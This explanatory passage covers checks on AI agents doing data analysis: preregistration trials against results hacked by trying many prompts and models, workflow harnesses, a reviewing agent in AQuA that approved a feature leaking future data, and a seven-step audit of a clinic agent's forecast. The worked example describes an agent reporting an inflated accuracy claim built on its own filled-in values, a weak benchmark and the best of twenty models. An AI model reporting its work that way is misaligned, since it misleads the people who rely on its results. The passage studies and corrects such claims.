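The researchers tested this on two tasks without a real effect. In one, language models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, the models judged whether people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two days, which was true about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as a hack if it was at least 3 percentage points above the true rate.

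The next model failed to reproduce the hack in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. In Thomas and colleagues' own preregistered experiment, the hack disappeared in 6 of 7 cases. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. In a simulation with real effects, switching to the next model did not detectably reduce statistical power.

Much of the protection probably comes from getting a new random result. In the diet results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the threshold. After a hack, the next model crossed it in 12 of 44 cases (27%). A configuration that had worked once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work again, which suggests that many of the hacks were luck. The threshold was low enough to cross by luck, since a model guessing at random on 100 diaries would reach 53% about 31% of the time.

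The proposal reduces selective reporting but doesn't remove it, since about a quarter of the hacks survived. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the successful one, although registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or making plans public after a delay. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would offer little protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack.

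A more basic problem for forecasts is that a new language model does not provide new data. In these tests, the language model produced the data, but the clinic's agent writes a script, which will give the same result on the same 72 months whichever model runs it. If the agent chose the best of twenty forecasting models on year 6, preregistering that script for the next language model would reproduce the same overly favorable score. A new language model that wrote its own analysis might choose differently, but it would face the same chance variation in the data, so the clinic needs data from new months.

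*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly for registering plans, including plans for forecasts and their held-out data. It argues that commitment matters more when reruns are cheap, because they make it easier to search for a good result. This is its response to the objection that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The argument is sound, but it is not a test of how well registration works.

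### Workflow harnesses and adversarial experiments

A workflow harness puts fixed steps and checks around an agent, in addition to the program that runs its code. The survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides the work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair. The harness checks intermediate results, so it can catch a silent failure before later steps build on it. For example, it might stop the clinic's agent when a merge turns 72 rows into 144.

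The survey also identifies problems that such checks don't solve. An agent may guess whether a blank month means no patients or no record, then pass that guess to the next step as a fact. It may also guess the meaning of a vague term in a request, such as "growth", instead of asking. Zhou and colleagues propose research on these problems but don't test whether a five-stage harness makes analyses more accurate. The closest evidence comes from the seven hydrology tasks described earlier.

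*AQuA* (2026) describes a stricter design for trading research, which its developers adopted after finding a leak in an earlier version. In that version, one agent wrote features as code and another checked them for future information. The reviewing agent approved a feature that used later values because its description mentioned only past trading volume. In the new version, agents can only combine operations from a fixed list, and every operation over time reads only values up to the current moment. If those operations are correct, this kind of leak can't occur. However, agents can't build features that need other operations, and the restriction doesn't stop them from picking the best of many models.

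*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that agents spend more effort trying to refute their findings. Fa and Culjak asked two agents to study vitamin D and depression in the same American health survey, one to find a link and the other to find none. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), while the second reported no significant link (p = 0.855).

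The two agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. When both results are expressed in the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second result is therefore less precise, but it isn't evidence against the first.

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim come with the best attempt to refute it. They cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis while limiting false positives, but POPPER only analyses existing data. Their wider standard is untested. An agent told to find fault may also reject a true result, as happened under Balani and Panda's harsh prompt.

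The most informative adversarial experiment for the text-message reminders would be to send them to a random half of the clinic's patients next year and compare attendance between the two halves. Reanalyzing the old records cannot replace that comparison.

### A release check for the clinic

Suppose six counts are missing from the clinic's file: July and August of year 3, December of year 5, and March, August and October of year 6. The agent fills in December by linear interpolation and the three held-out months of year 6 with its own forecasts. It fits the seasonal ARIMA model from the earlier example and reports that the model "predicts monthly visits with an average error of 4 visits, 94% below a naive benchmark".

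The manager, or someone helping her, can check this claim in seven steps:

1. Count the real and filled values. The file has 72 rows but only 66 recorded counts. The held-out year has 9.
2. Confirm the cut-off date. The filled December value of 610 depends on January of year 6. Using the previous December plus 15 gives 590 instead. With the same coefficients, every forecast then equals the value a year earlier plus 15, and the mean absolute error (MAE) over the twelve rows rises from 4.1 to 6.9 visits.
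3. Recompute the metric from the saved forecasts. A separate script also gets 6.9, so the agent's arithmetic was correct. The script shows that the "naive benchmark" repeated the December value all year, which gave it an error of 72 visits.
4. Compare with the seasonal-naive forecast. On the same twelve rows, its error is 21.9 visits.
5. Score only the real held-out months. On those nine months, the model's error is 9.2 visits and the seasonal-naive forecast's is 24.2.
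6. List every model tried. The log shows twenty, all scored on year 6. If they were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula would put the winner's error on new data at about 11 visits. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 13.
7. Register the next forecast. Before year 7 begins, the clinic saves the model's twelve forecasts and the seasonal-naive ones with a timestamp, as TS-Arena does for live series. It also records how it will score them and what it will do about missing months.

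A more accurate headline would be: "On nine held-out months with recorded counts, the model's forecasts were off by 9 visits on average, compared with 24 for last year's values. We chose the model from twenty using those same months, so next year's error will probably be larger." The model still looks useful, but its advantage over a sensible benchmark is 62%, or roughly half after allowing for the choice among twenty models, instead of 94%.

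The checks can also improve the forecast. If a receptionist finds the December count of 610 in a paper diary, the agent can use it legitimately. The model's error on the nine months then falls to 5.5 visits, compared with 22 for the seasonal-naive forecast.

The first five steps require little more than a short script and access to the agent's files. Listing the models requires a complete log. The registered forecast takes a year to score in full, although the first month provides some evidence. The example shows how the checks work together, but not how often they would catch a real agent's mistakes.

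### Expert, second agent or fixed script

A fixed script is best for questions with a definite answer, such as how many values are real or what the MAE is. It gives the same answer every time and is not biased toward a good result. But a script can contain mistakes, such as the badly placed dates in the trading test. Before relying on a script, the user should plant a known error, such as a value from the future, and see whether it finds the error.

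A second agent can read long logs and suggest where to look, but its approval is weak evidence. In *AQuA*, the author and reviewer agents had the same blind spot. A model from another developer may make different mistakes, though it too could judge a feature by its description instead of the rows the feature uses. The reviewer is more useful if it has to run a test and save the output so someone else can check the result.

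The data can't show whether staff stopped counting because the waiting room was full, or whether prescription numbers arrive before the forecast is due. Questions like these need someone who knows the clinic. Experts also make mistakes. When Yang and colleagues labelled their notebooks for leakage, they had to correct 7 of the 100 initial labels after comparing them with the detector's results. An expert's time is expensive, so it makes sense to run the script first and ask the expert only about what it can't check.
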